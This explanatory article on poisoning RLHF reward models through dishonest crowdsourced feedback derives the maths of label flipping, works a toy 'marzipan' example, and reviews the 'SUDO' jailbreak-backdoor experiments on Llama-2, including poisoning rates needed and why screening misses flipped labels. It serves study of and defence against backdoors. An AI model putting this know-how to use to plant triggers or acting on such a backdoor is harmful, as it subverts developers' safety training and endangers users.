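# Reward model poisoning through crowdsourced human feedback

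## How people's choices become a reward score

Reward model poisoning means deliberately corrupting the human feedback that developers use to train language models. A good answer is hard to define by rule but fairly easy to recognise, so developers show people several answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, called the reward model, on those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The choices often come from online contractors or a chatbot's own users. A contractor or user who follows a plan and answers dishonestly often enough can teach the reward model to overrate a word, a name or a kind of behaviour.

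### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. Each ranking was split into pairs, giving six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which response in each pair ranked higher. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to earn high scores from the reward model on further prompts, with no person rating its responses. The model being trained in this step is called the policy, and the copy from before this step is called the reference model.

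*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a looser arrangement at Anthropic. Crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model about whatever they liked and chose the better of two responses at each turn. Early in the project, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, or around 4% each on average, so one person's share of crowdsourced data is not always tiny.

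Training recipes have grown more complicated since then. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used problems with checkable answers for their large reinforcement learning stage and added preference-based reward models only near the end, to refine the result. Other developers still train models with preference scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers built reward models on Llama 3.1 70B, with the same loss function that OpenAI used in 2022.

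### The Bradley–Terry model

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Nobody writes down a score, so the reward model has to infer scores from choices. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Call the prompt x, the two responses A and B, and the score r. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

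The quantity inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of zero means a coin toss, and a large positive margin means that nearly everyone should pick A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

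Suppose somebody asks how to keep bread fresh, and a partly trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), about 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller picks A, but it rises to −log 0.31, or 1.17, if a dishonest labeller swaps the two labels (label flipping).

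The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the margin. In this case, an honest label pushes the margin up with a force of 0.31 and the flipped label pushes it down with a force of 0.69, so a label that contradicts what the reward model has already learned has more than twice the effect of one that confirms it. The forces balance when the margin equals the logarithm of the odds among the votes. With 69 votes for A and 31 for B, the margin settles at 0.8. Each label from a dishonest minority therefore shrinks the margin even if the majority still prefers A, unless the developer collects several labels for each pair and keeps only the majority's choice.

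### Keeping the policy close, and dropping the scorer

A policy trained on reward alone would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. In its standard form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the policy writes.

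This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model would give a certain response once in a thousand times, all its rivals have equal scores, and poisoning adds 0.8 to its score alone. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy gives that response about five times in a thousand. With β at 0.1, it gives it about three times in four. The same distortion of the reward can therefore have a barely noticeable or a dominant effect, depending on β, which the contributor does not choose. Real training also differs from the ideal because the policy learns only from responses it produces, so a response's inflated score has no chance to reinforce it if the policy never produces it. A poisoned reward model therefore does not guarantee a poisoned policy,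 and experiments have to measure the effect on the policy separately.

Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to get rid of the reward model. Turned around, it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many terms to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The reward model's loss can then be written with log-probability ratios in place of scores, and a developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Under DPO, a pair with a flipped label acts on the language model's own probabilities, and there is no separate reward model to inspect first.

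*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also removed the need for pairs. Its method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single responses marked good or bad, the kind of feedback a thumbs-up button supplies. It computes the same log-probability ratio and compares it with a reference point, which is roughly how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average. Training then pushes the ratio above that point for approved responses and below it for disapproved ones.

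KTO also handles surprising feedback differently. DPO makes its largest corrections on the pairs that the policy currently orders most wrongly. The KTO loss flattens at both extremes, so an approved response with a ratio far below the reference point contributes almost nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this can help if the example is mislabeled, but is a drawback if the example is correct and hard to learn. KTO therefore gives some protection against votes for text that the policy has already moved strongly away from, but little against votes for text near the reference point.

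Developers can also train a separate reward model on single reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model called P[Love], trained on a million conversations with Meta AI, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction from the user. The responses it scored highly were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

### What a contributor controls

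The harm a dishonest contributor can do depends first on which parts of the data they control. In the narrowest case, they control only the labels. Someone else supplies the prompts and responses, and the contributor can only misreport a preference. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes this kind of attacker, who can flip up to a fixed number of labels.

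Anthropic's crowdworkers had more control over the data, because the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023) base their attack on this arrangement in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker can put anything into the prompt and then prefer the worse of two responses, but cannot write the responses. They point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another judge the responses. OpenAI came close to this with InstructGPT. Most prompts came from customers, OpenAI accepted at most 200 from any one user, and contractors ranked the responses.

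Chatbot users are in a similar position but give a weaker form of feedback, voting on one answer instead of choosing between two. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who chooses the prompt and the vote, while the model writes the answer. The paper contrasts this user with the attackers in several earlier studies, who control both the prompt and the answer. The user can still influence what the model writes, since a prompt can ask for particular text.

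An attacker who supplies whole preference pairs, for instance in a ready-made dataset that a developer downloads, can write a response around the exact word they want to promote and pair it with a dull or broken answer marked as the loser. Success rates for such attackers are a poor guide to what a worker who can only choose between two given answers could achieve.

### Honest disagreement as cover

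Dishonest labels are harder to spot because honest people agree only moderately. OpenAI's screened and trained contractors chose the same response as one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Newer figures are a little higher, with *TaP* (2025) reporting human agreement approaching 80% on 300 samples.

Most disagreement between annotators reflects reasonable differences in judgment rather than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found real conflict in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Standard reward models gave divisive pairs score margins much like those of pairs on which everybody agreed, so the finished scores do not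 show where the labels conflicted.

Ordinary disagreement between labellers can hide deliberate flipping. Suppose honest labellers agree 72.6% of the time and one worker flips one in twenty labels at random. By a rough calculation, that worker's agreement with an honest colleague falls to about 70.3%. To tell this drop from chance with ordinary confidence, a developer would need around 1,600 comparisons labelled by both people for each suspect. Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement. It spot-checked their writing, and a dishonest worker who writes well would pass that check.

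Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, because each may express an unusual but sincere taste. That seems right for style and tone, but it is less convincing where a label favours a plain falsehood or an answer that ignores the question, since a reviewer can check the answer against the facts or the question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already reported that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer and that low agreement made quality control of the hired labellers harder.

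### Triggers and payloads

An attacker can manipulate the prompt or the response. A trigger is a string in the prompt that changes which responses the poisoned model scores higher. A payload is the word, name or behaviour in the response that the attacker wants scored highly. Triggers and payloads affect pairwise training very differently, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

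To see this, split the score into a part that depends on the prompt alone and a part that depends on the response as well: r(x, y) = h(x) + g(x, y). The margin between A and B is then

[h(x) + g(x, A)] − [h(x) + g(x, B)] = g(x, A) − g(x, B),

and h(x) has gone. In the bread example, let a secret word in the prompt add 5 points to everything. The scores become 6.2 and 5.4, the margin is still 0.8, and the predicted preference is still 69%. No quantity of preference pairs can teach the reward model that prompts with the secret word deserve a high score, because no pair bears on the question. Nor would it matter to the policy if they could. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a prompt term lead to the same optimal policy.

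A trigger can therefore work only through g, by changing which response scores higher. Rando and Tramèr define an attack as successful if the harmless response scores higher when the trigger is absent from the prompt and the harmful one scores higher when it is present.

A payload usually appears in only one of the two responses, so the score the reward model has learned to give it directly changes the margin. If response B contains a promoted name that adds one point, B rises from 0.4 to 1.4, the margin falls to −0.2, and the predicted preference for A drops from 69% to 45%. The policy can then gain that point by writing the name in response to any prompt where the name still scores well. When both responses contain the name, its value cancels too, and the reward model learns nothing about the name from that pair. An attacker can also combine a payload with a trigger, so that the payload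 raises the score only when the trigger is present.

The prompt term h(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when a reward model is trained on single votes. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes reward models of this second type, which classify one response at a time as good or bad. Their predicted chance of approval depends on the whole score, including h(x). If someone approves every answer to prompts that contain a certain word, the model can reduce its loss by giving every response to those prompts a high score. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for the values that KTO is based on. With the reference point held fixed, adding a prompt term changes those values without changing any pairwise preference.

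The inflated prompt score raises the scores of both answers to the same prompt equally, so it does not affect the choice between them. It causes harm when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to decide which conversations to use in the next round of training.

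## A worked example: raising the score of one off-topic word

A payload that appears in only one of two responses changes the margin between them. A reward model with a single adjustable number is enough to show how far a contributor can push that change. Take the word "marzipan", slipped into answers about tax returns and bicycle repair. Suppose the reward model already scores the quality of every response correctly and has one thing left to learn:

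score = quality + w if the response contains the word, and quality alone if it does not.

A dishonest contributor supplies n comparisons. Each compares two equally good responses, only one of which contains "marzipan", and the contributor always picks that one. The word appears nowhere else in the data. Real reward models have up to billions of parameters and no separate parameter for each word's score, so the figures below are calculated from an invented case to illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements.

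### How the score grows

Quality cancels in the poisoned comparisons, which leaves a margin of exactly w. Under the Bradley–Terry loss each comparison then costs log(1 + e^(−w)), and that cost keeps falling however large w becomes. With no opposing force there is no best finite value. Wu and colleagues write their loss this way, as a plain sum over comparisons. In practice w stops growing because training ends or because the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, include such a penalty in a theoretical study of how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. With only one parameter, their objective becomes

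n · log(1 + e^(−w)) + (L/2) · w²,

where L sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

n / (1 + e^w) = L · w.

The left side is the combined upward push of the n comparisons, and the right side is the penalty's downward pull. With L = 1, the solutions are:

| Poisoned comparisons (n) | w | Predicted chance that the response with the word beats an equally good one |
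|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.13 | 89.4% |
| 200 | 3.91 | 98.0% |
| 2,000 | 5.83 | 99.7% |

Using a hundred times as many comparisons less than triples w. Each comparison pushes w up with a force of 1/(1 + e^w), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.02 once w reaches 3.91, because by then the model already predicts that the word will win. The first comparison raises w to 0.40, while the 201st adds about 0.004. For large w the equation is close to w = ln(n/L) − ln w, so ten times as many poisoned comparisons add ln 10, or about 2.3, minus a small correction. The steps in the table are 1.8 and 1.9.

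Rando and Tramèr also found diminishing returns in real reward models once the poisoning rate passed 5%. The similarity is suggestive at best, because they measured accuracy, which has a lower limit, and their attack depended on a trigger.

The equation can be rearranged to give the number of comparisons needed for a chosen score, n = L · w · (1 + e^w), which grows exponentially with the score. This growth depends on the word being either present or absent. The attacker whom Nika and colleagues study can choose how much the two responses differ. If the word can be present to a degree z, the margin is w · z. The model has to raise w further to account for a win on a small difference, although a difference close to zero hardly moves w at all. The attacker needs the fewest comparisons when w · z ≈ 1.28. The number is then about 3.6 · L · w², the one-parameter version of their bound, so a score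 of 5.83 would take about 122 comparisons instead of 2,000. A word can't be partly present, but a real reward model works on internal numerical features, where partial differences do exist. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can find a pair of responses with any difference they like and has full knowledge of the training environment, which is true of few crowdworkers.

### Poison count or poisoning rate

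If we add a million honest comparisons that don't contain "marzipan", 200 poisoned comparisons still give 3.91. In each honest comparison, w is missing from both scores, so the margin doesn't depend on w and the loss has zero slope with respect to w. When the loss is summed and the penalty is fixed, the result therefore depends only on the number of poisoned comparisons.

Many developers average the loss over the dataset instead. If N is the total number of comparisons and λ the strength of the penalty, the condition becomes

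(n/N) / (1 + e^w) = λ · w.

The poison now affects w only through n/N, the poisoning rate. With λ at 0.0001, 200 poisoned comparisons among 10,000 give a w of 3.91, as before. The same 200 give 2.13 among 100,000 and 0.67 among a million. The word's predicted win rate falls from 98% at 10,000 comparisons to 66% at a million. The added comparisons contain no evidence about the word, but they shrink the weight of each poisoned comparison in the average while the penalty stays the same. A developer who lowered λ in proportion to 1/N would undo the dilution completely.

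Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. If the loss is a smooth average and the clean data determine a definite best setting of the parameters, a small share ε of poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The shift is the poison's push on the parameters divided by the curvature of the clean loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. In the toy model, all the curvature comes from the penalty, so the predicted shift is ε/(2λ). For 200 poisoned comparisons in ten million, the predicted shift is 0.1 and the exact shift is 0.095.

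Their theorem also implies that performance on clean data worsens only with the square of ε, so a small amount of poison would be very hard to detect from average performance. But their pre-training runs did not follow this square law, so at least one of the smooth theory's assumptions fails there. In the toy example, the poison has no effect on clean test pairs because none of them contains the word.

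Both versions of the equation describe a model trained until it converges, so a developer who stops early gets a different result. Suppose w starts at 0, there is no penalty, and each poisoned comparison raises w by 0.1/(1 + e^w) while clean comparisons leave it unchanged. After 20, 200 and 2,000 poisoned steps, w is about 0.8, 2.9 and 5.3. The growth is again roughly logarithmic and does not depend on the size of the dataset. If training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, w decays more during longer stretches of clean data, so the proportion of poisoned comparisons matters again.

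Experiments with language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success of a fixed number of poisoned ones. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, based partly on their finding that poisoned examples were less effective individually when packed densely into the same batches. The toy model also needs a certain amount of poisoned data, but with plain gradient steps, ten poisoned comparisons in one batch move w about as far as ten in separate batches. Souly and colleagues did not train any reward models.

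Rando and Tramèr argue that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples. In their experiments, two passes of reinforcement learning at 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts in total. This does not clearly separate the two explanations. The dataset size was fixed, so the 5% run also had more distinct poisoned examples, and its reward model had been trained on all of them. Readers need both the percentage and the count to interpret a study's results.

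### Honest comparisons that contain the word

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else uses the word. Suppose honest labellers also come across "marzipan" in one of two equally good answers and, 50 times, prefer the other answer. With 200 votes for the word and 50 against, and no penalty, w settles at the logarithm of the odds, ln(200/50) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The model then predicts that the answer containing the word will win four times in five, which matches the votes. Restoring the penalty with L = 1 lowers w only to 1.35, because the honest votes now provide nearly all the restraint on w.

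Ten honest comparisons that the word loses are enough to lower w from 3.91 to 2.74. At w = 3.91, a loss pulls w down with a force of 0.98, while another win pushes it up with a force of only 0.02. To get the same drop by removing poisoned comparisons, the developer would have to find and delete about 155 of the 200.

Common words already have this protection. Suppose a word appears on one side of 10,000 honest comparisons and wins half of them. Adding 200 poisoned wins gives w = ln(5,200/5,000), or 0.04, a hundredth of the weight that the same poisoning gives "marzipan". Halder and colleagues' rule also gives 0.04, by dividing a push of 100 (200 comparisons at 0.5 each) by a curvature of 2,500 (10,000 comparisons at 0.25 each).

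This also resolves part of the dispute over counts and rates. Even under a summed loss, a rate matters once honest data bear on the word. The relevant rate is the share of poison among comparisons where the word appears on only one side. A dataset can be 99.9% honest and still contain no honest comparisons that bear on a particular rare word. Nika and colleagues derive bounds that cover the opposite extreme, the worst case in which all of the clean data work against the attacker. Their upper limit on the number of poisoned comparisons therefore rises in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

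### From the score to the policy

With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength β, a reward bonus of w for "marzipan" multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing the word by e^(w/β), provided that answers with and without it are otherwise alike. In this example, the reference model writes the word once in a million answers, and 200 poisoned comparisons produce a bonus of w = 3.9.

| β | Factor on the odds | Chance that the ideal policy writes the word | Poisoned comparisons needed for an even chance (L = 1) |
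|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.005% | about 14 million |
| 0.5 | 2,440 | 0.24% | about 6,900 |
| 0.2 | 294 million | 99.7% | 47 |

All three rows use the same reward model, but users would see marzipan mentioned in one answer in 20,000 in the first row and in nearly every answer in the last.

Comparing the 3.9-point reward gain with the penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the jump easier to follow. A policy that always wrote the word would be at a Kullback–Leibler distance of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, from the reference model. At β = 0.5, the penalty for that distance is 6.9 points, which exceeds the gain. At β = 0.2, the penalty is only 2.8 points, so the change produces a net gain.

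A low β also undoes the diminishing returns. The score w grows roughly with the logarithm of n, but the policy depends on e^(w/β), so the odds grow roughly as a power of n, close to the fifth power at β = 0.2. Twenty poisoned comparisons give the word a 4% chance, 47 give it an even chance, and 200 make it nearly certain. A developer who looked only at the scores would see w rise only from 2.1 to 3.9 over the same range.

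Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the word appears far less often if the squared penalty is kept. Let d be the change in the word's log-odds, with the penalty now applied to d, as in Nika and colleagues' version of DPO. The balance becomes n · β/(1 + e^(β·d)) = L · d. With 200 pairs and β = 0.2, d is 7.4, and the policy writes the word in about one in 600 answers, compared with 99.7% of answers with a separate reward model. This agrees with their general finding that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the attacker's target gets further from the reference model. However, the comparison depends heavily on the penalty, which the original form of DPO lacks. Without it, only the end of training or an honest comparison would limit d.

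### A word the policy never writes

The 99.7% figure assumes an ideal policy optimized over every possible response. Real training can reinforce only what the policy produces. If the policy writes "marzipan" once in a million answers and training draws 100,000 samples, the word appears 0.1 times on average, and in about nine runs out of ten it never appears. In those runs, the 3.9 extra points have no effect because the reward model never scores a response containing the word. Training would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of the word appearing at least once. A single appearance leads to only one update, which must raise the word's probability enough for it to appear again.

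Rando and Tramèr describe the same obstacle when explaining why the policy was harder to poison than the reward model. Once reinforcement learning begins, their attacker can influence what the policy samples only through the prompts, which they assume the developer uses in both stages. With more poisoned prompts, the policy tries the rewarded behaviour more often. In the toy example, suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 training prompts lead the policy to mention marzipan once in a hundred answers. The word then appears about ten times during training instead of 0.1 times, though only in answers to those prompts. The example cannot show whether the habit spreads to questions about tax returns.

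Supervised fine-tuning can remove this obstacle. Some developers first train the model to imitate the chosen responses from the preference data. If 200 of 40,000 chosen responses contain the word, a model that imitates them accurately will write it in about one answer in 200, or about 500 times in 100,000 samples. Rando and Tramèr included poisoned data at this stage. They describe this as a simplification and state that the attack also works when that data is clean. But their attack targeted harmful compliance, which an unaligned model produces fairly often, so their claim does not extend to a one-in-a-million word. DPO avoids the problem because it trains directly on the supplied responses, so the policy does not have to generate the word first.

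### What one adjustable number leaves out

The toy example assumes two equally good responses, which a contributor rarely gets. Suppose the answer with the word is worse by 2 points, a gap at which honest people would pick the other one 88% of the time. With quality scores held fixed, 200 dishonest choices now raise w to 5.6, since the word's bonus must also offset the lower quality. If the answer with the word is 2 points better, w reaches only 2.4, because quality already explains most of the wins. A real reward model learns the quality scores too, so it would account for some of the unexpected choices by scoring bad answers higher. Uneven quality also limits the effect of a given w. Wu and colleagues judge a promotion attack by how often the target scores at least as high as an alternative drawn from the same distribution. A bonus of 3.9 puts the target ahead of only those alternatives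 whose quality lead is smaller than 3.9.

Words also share features inside a neural network. If the model's internal representations of "almond" and "marzipan" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a linear reward model gives "almond" half of the bonus for "marzipan", nearly 2 points, even though no poisoned response mentions almonds. Honest comparisons about almonds will correct this, but they also lower the score of "marzipan", from 3.91 to 3.68 if they hold "almond" at zero. Clean data can therefore lower a word's score without containing that word, though only slightly in this case.

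Honest comparisons can also strengthen the attack by raising the word's score. Suppose every poisoned winner is a bulleted list that mentions marzipan, and lists have their own adjustable score, v, under the same penalty. The two features always appear together in the poisoned winners, so the penalty splits the credit evenly and each gets 2.24. If we then add 200 honest comparisons between a list and a plain paragraph, with no marzipan in either, and each format wins 100, the list score falls to 0.08. The word now accounts for nearly all of the preference for the poisoned winners, so its score rises to 3.85.

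Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an effect of this kind in language models. They told a teacher model to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael in German and the rest in English. Replacing the ordinary lists with general instruction data returned the rate to zero, so the clean data had to resemble the poison closely.

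Clarke and colleagues explain this with a two-feature regression in which the strength of the hidden behaviour is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c count the poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, and a and c express how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the behavior to the task or the trigger. With the constants Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration and q at 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises the strength from 0.03 to 0.76. They fine-tuned small models and an image classifier but did not test reward models, so it is unknown how far the effect extends to preference data. The effect complicates the evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful question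 that lacked the trigger and received a refusal, so their data already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

The toy's one feature also exists before training begins, whereas a neural network builds its features as it learns. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a small classifier exactly under both conditions to find how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls only a small share of the data. With fixed features, cutting the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier also learns a feature that lines up with the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Their model uses a squared loss and class labels instead of preferences, but they saw the same gap in networks trained on standard image datasets. A developer who took the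 toy's 200 or 2,000 comparisons as a safe minimum could therefore be badly wrong about a network that learns its own features.

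## A secret word in annotators' prompts

A crowdworker who doesn't write the responses can't put "marzipan" in them, but can still put a trigger in the prompt and then misreport which response is better. Rando and Tramèr tested this attack in November 2023 on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Llama-2, an open language model from Meta. They started with about 42,500 comparisons in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the more harmless of two responses. To simulate a dishonest worker, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs. The word comes from the Unix command that lets a user act as administrator. If the attack succeeds, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the prompt contains the word.

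At the lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.5%, 212 conversations were poisoned. These were the only data with the trigger in the prompt, and their labels all favored the same kind of answer. The honest comparisons counter the attack only indirectly. A reward model that has learned to prefer harmless answers normally keeps preferring them when an unfamiliar word appears in the prompt, so the poisoned pairs have to teach it an exception.

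### How far the reward model turned

Rando and Tramèr trained reward models of both sizes at each poisoning rate. They tested each one on about 2,200 new pairs, first unchanged and then with the trigger added to every prompt. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the response that the original crowdworker preferred.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
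|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

On ordinary prompts, the 7B model stayed at about 74% however much poison the data contained, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong. With the trigger, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5% at 0.5% poisoning and to 28.2% at 5%. (The paper's introduction gives a fall from 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two sizes. One passage also gives the lowest rate as 0.05%, but 212 conversations are 0.5% of the data.)

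At 28.2% accuracy, the reward model's scores tend to reverse the crowdworkers' choices, with the rejected response getting the higher score in nearly 72% of pairs. If the trigger had merely made the scores unrelated to those choices, accuracy would be 50%.

Even a perfect attack would lower accuracy only to about 26%. The 7B model already gets about 26% of ordinary pairs wrong, and if the trigger reversed its ordering of every pair, those would become its only correct answers. If we assume that the trigger reverses right and wrong orderings equally often, we can estimate that it reversed about 65% of pairs at 0.5% poisoning (212 conversations) and 95% at 5% (about 2,100 conversations).

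Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, not on how much higher. Rando and Tramèr also compared the gap between the two scores with and without the trigger. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs with the largest gaps on ordinary prompts became the ones that the trigger reversed most strongly.

Reward model size made no clear difference. The 13B model was slightly harder to poison at 0.5% and easier at 3%, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

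The choice of examples had no consistent effect either. An attacker might hope to save effort by flipping only the pairs with the widest gap between the harmless and the harmful response, which Rando and Tramèr identified for their simulated attacker with a clean reward model. At 0.5% poisoning, the selected pairs did worse than random ones, leaving a triggered accuracy of 49.1% against 42.5%. At 3% they did better, with 29.0% against 38.2%, and at 5% the two were level. Poisoning only conversations about murder gave 54.4% at 0.5% and 36.3% at 1%. Rando and Tramèr call the three strategies comparable, which is generous given these gaps. With 2,200 test pairs, chance in the test set can explain a difference of about three points, but not nine or twelve. However, they report only one figure for each setting, so chance variation between training runs could explain the gaps as easily as the choice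 of strategy.

They also tried six other triggers on the 7B reward model, including a single-token symbol, a jumble of characters, a row of question marks and a phrase describing its own purpose. All worked about as well as the original, so a developer can't assume a trigger will be long or strange.

### The policy needed far more poison

Users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, so Rando and Tramèr next tested whether the distortion reached the policy. They trained policies of both sizes against the poisoned 7B reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. They generated responses to 224 test prompts, each with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so any difference in score came from the responses.

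At 4% poisoning, the answers to triggered prompts printed in the paper were still refusals and evasions. At 5%, the trigger made responses from both the 7B and 13B policies clearly more harmful, and at 10% the effect was stronger. The paper shows the spread of scores but does not count how many answers complied, so its 5% threshold is the lowest tested rate at which the difference was plain. The true threshold for this setup lies between 4% and 5%.

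Two changes made the attack work at a 3% poisoning rate. One was a second pass of reinforcement learning over the same prompts. The other was to poison only conversations about murder, which gave a backdoor that worked well on that topic and poorly on others. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons as well as its harmlessness comparisons had no effect on how widely the backdoor spread.

The average score on ordinary prompts did not fall as the poisoning rate rose, and Rando and Tramèr conclude that the attack preserves harmless behaviour when the trigger is absent. But in their samples at 10% poisoning, both policies answered most ordinary harmful requests with three dots. A clean reward model trained on harmlessness can score that as safe, but any developer who read the answers would notice a problem. The unpoisoned policies were not much more useful, and often replied only "Sorry,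 what?" They acknowledge that their training was brittle, and the threshold comes from a setup that produced poor chat models even without an attacker.

### Why 4% failed and 5% worked

The reward model's accuracy was 30.4% at a 4% poisoning rate and 28.2% at 5%, a small difference compared with the change in the policy. This suggests that the reward model was already corrupt enough at 4%. With more poisoning, the reward model also becomes more confident in its reversed preferences, and the policy is trained on more triggered prompts, about 2,130 at 5% compared with 1,700 at 4%. Rando and Tramèr cite both factors, because a larger reward and more attempts each make it easier for the policy to find and repeat harmful answers.

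The marzipan example had a similar threshold. Rando and Tramèr adjusted β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to stop their policies from degenerating, and a different setting might have moved the threshold. Some evidence for this comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used the same data and the same kind of trigger to poison Llama-2 7B through DPO, and found that a lower β made the model more vulnerable at both 4% and 5% poisoning.

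Rando and Tramèr offer another explanation, suggesting that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate label noise from honest disagreement between annotators. This doesn't fit their own results very well. Label noise enters when the reward model is trained, and at that stage 212 conversations were enough to cause most of the damage. Honest errors also tend to cancel out because they fall in both directions, whereas the labels on triggered prompts were all false in the same direction.

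In these experiments, reinforcement learning blocked small attacks but made the successful ones generalize. With 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger did not unlock harmful answers to new prompts and topics in 7B models trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, but it did after PPO.

### What happened with newer models

Rando and Tramèr poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data as well as the reward model's training data, though they state that the attack works without poisoning the fine-tuning data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They used the same Anthropic comparisons and flipped the labels in the same way, but their trigger was an ordinary English sentence. Their models were Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7B to 8B. They judged success by reading the answers to harmful questions.

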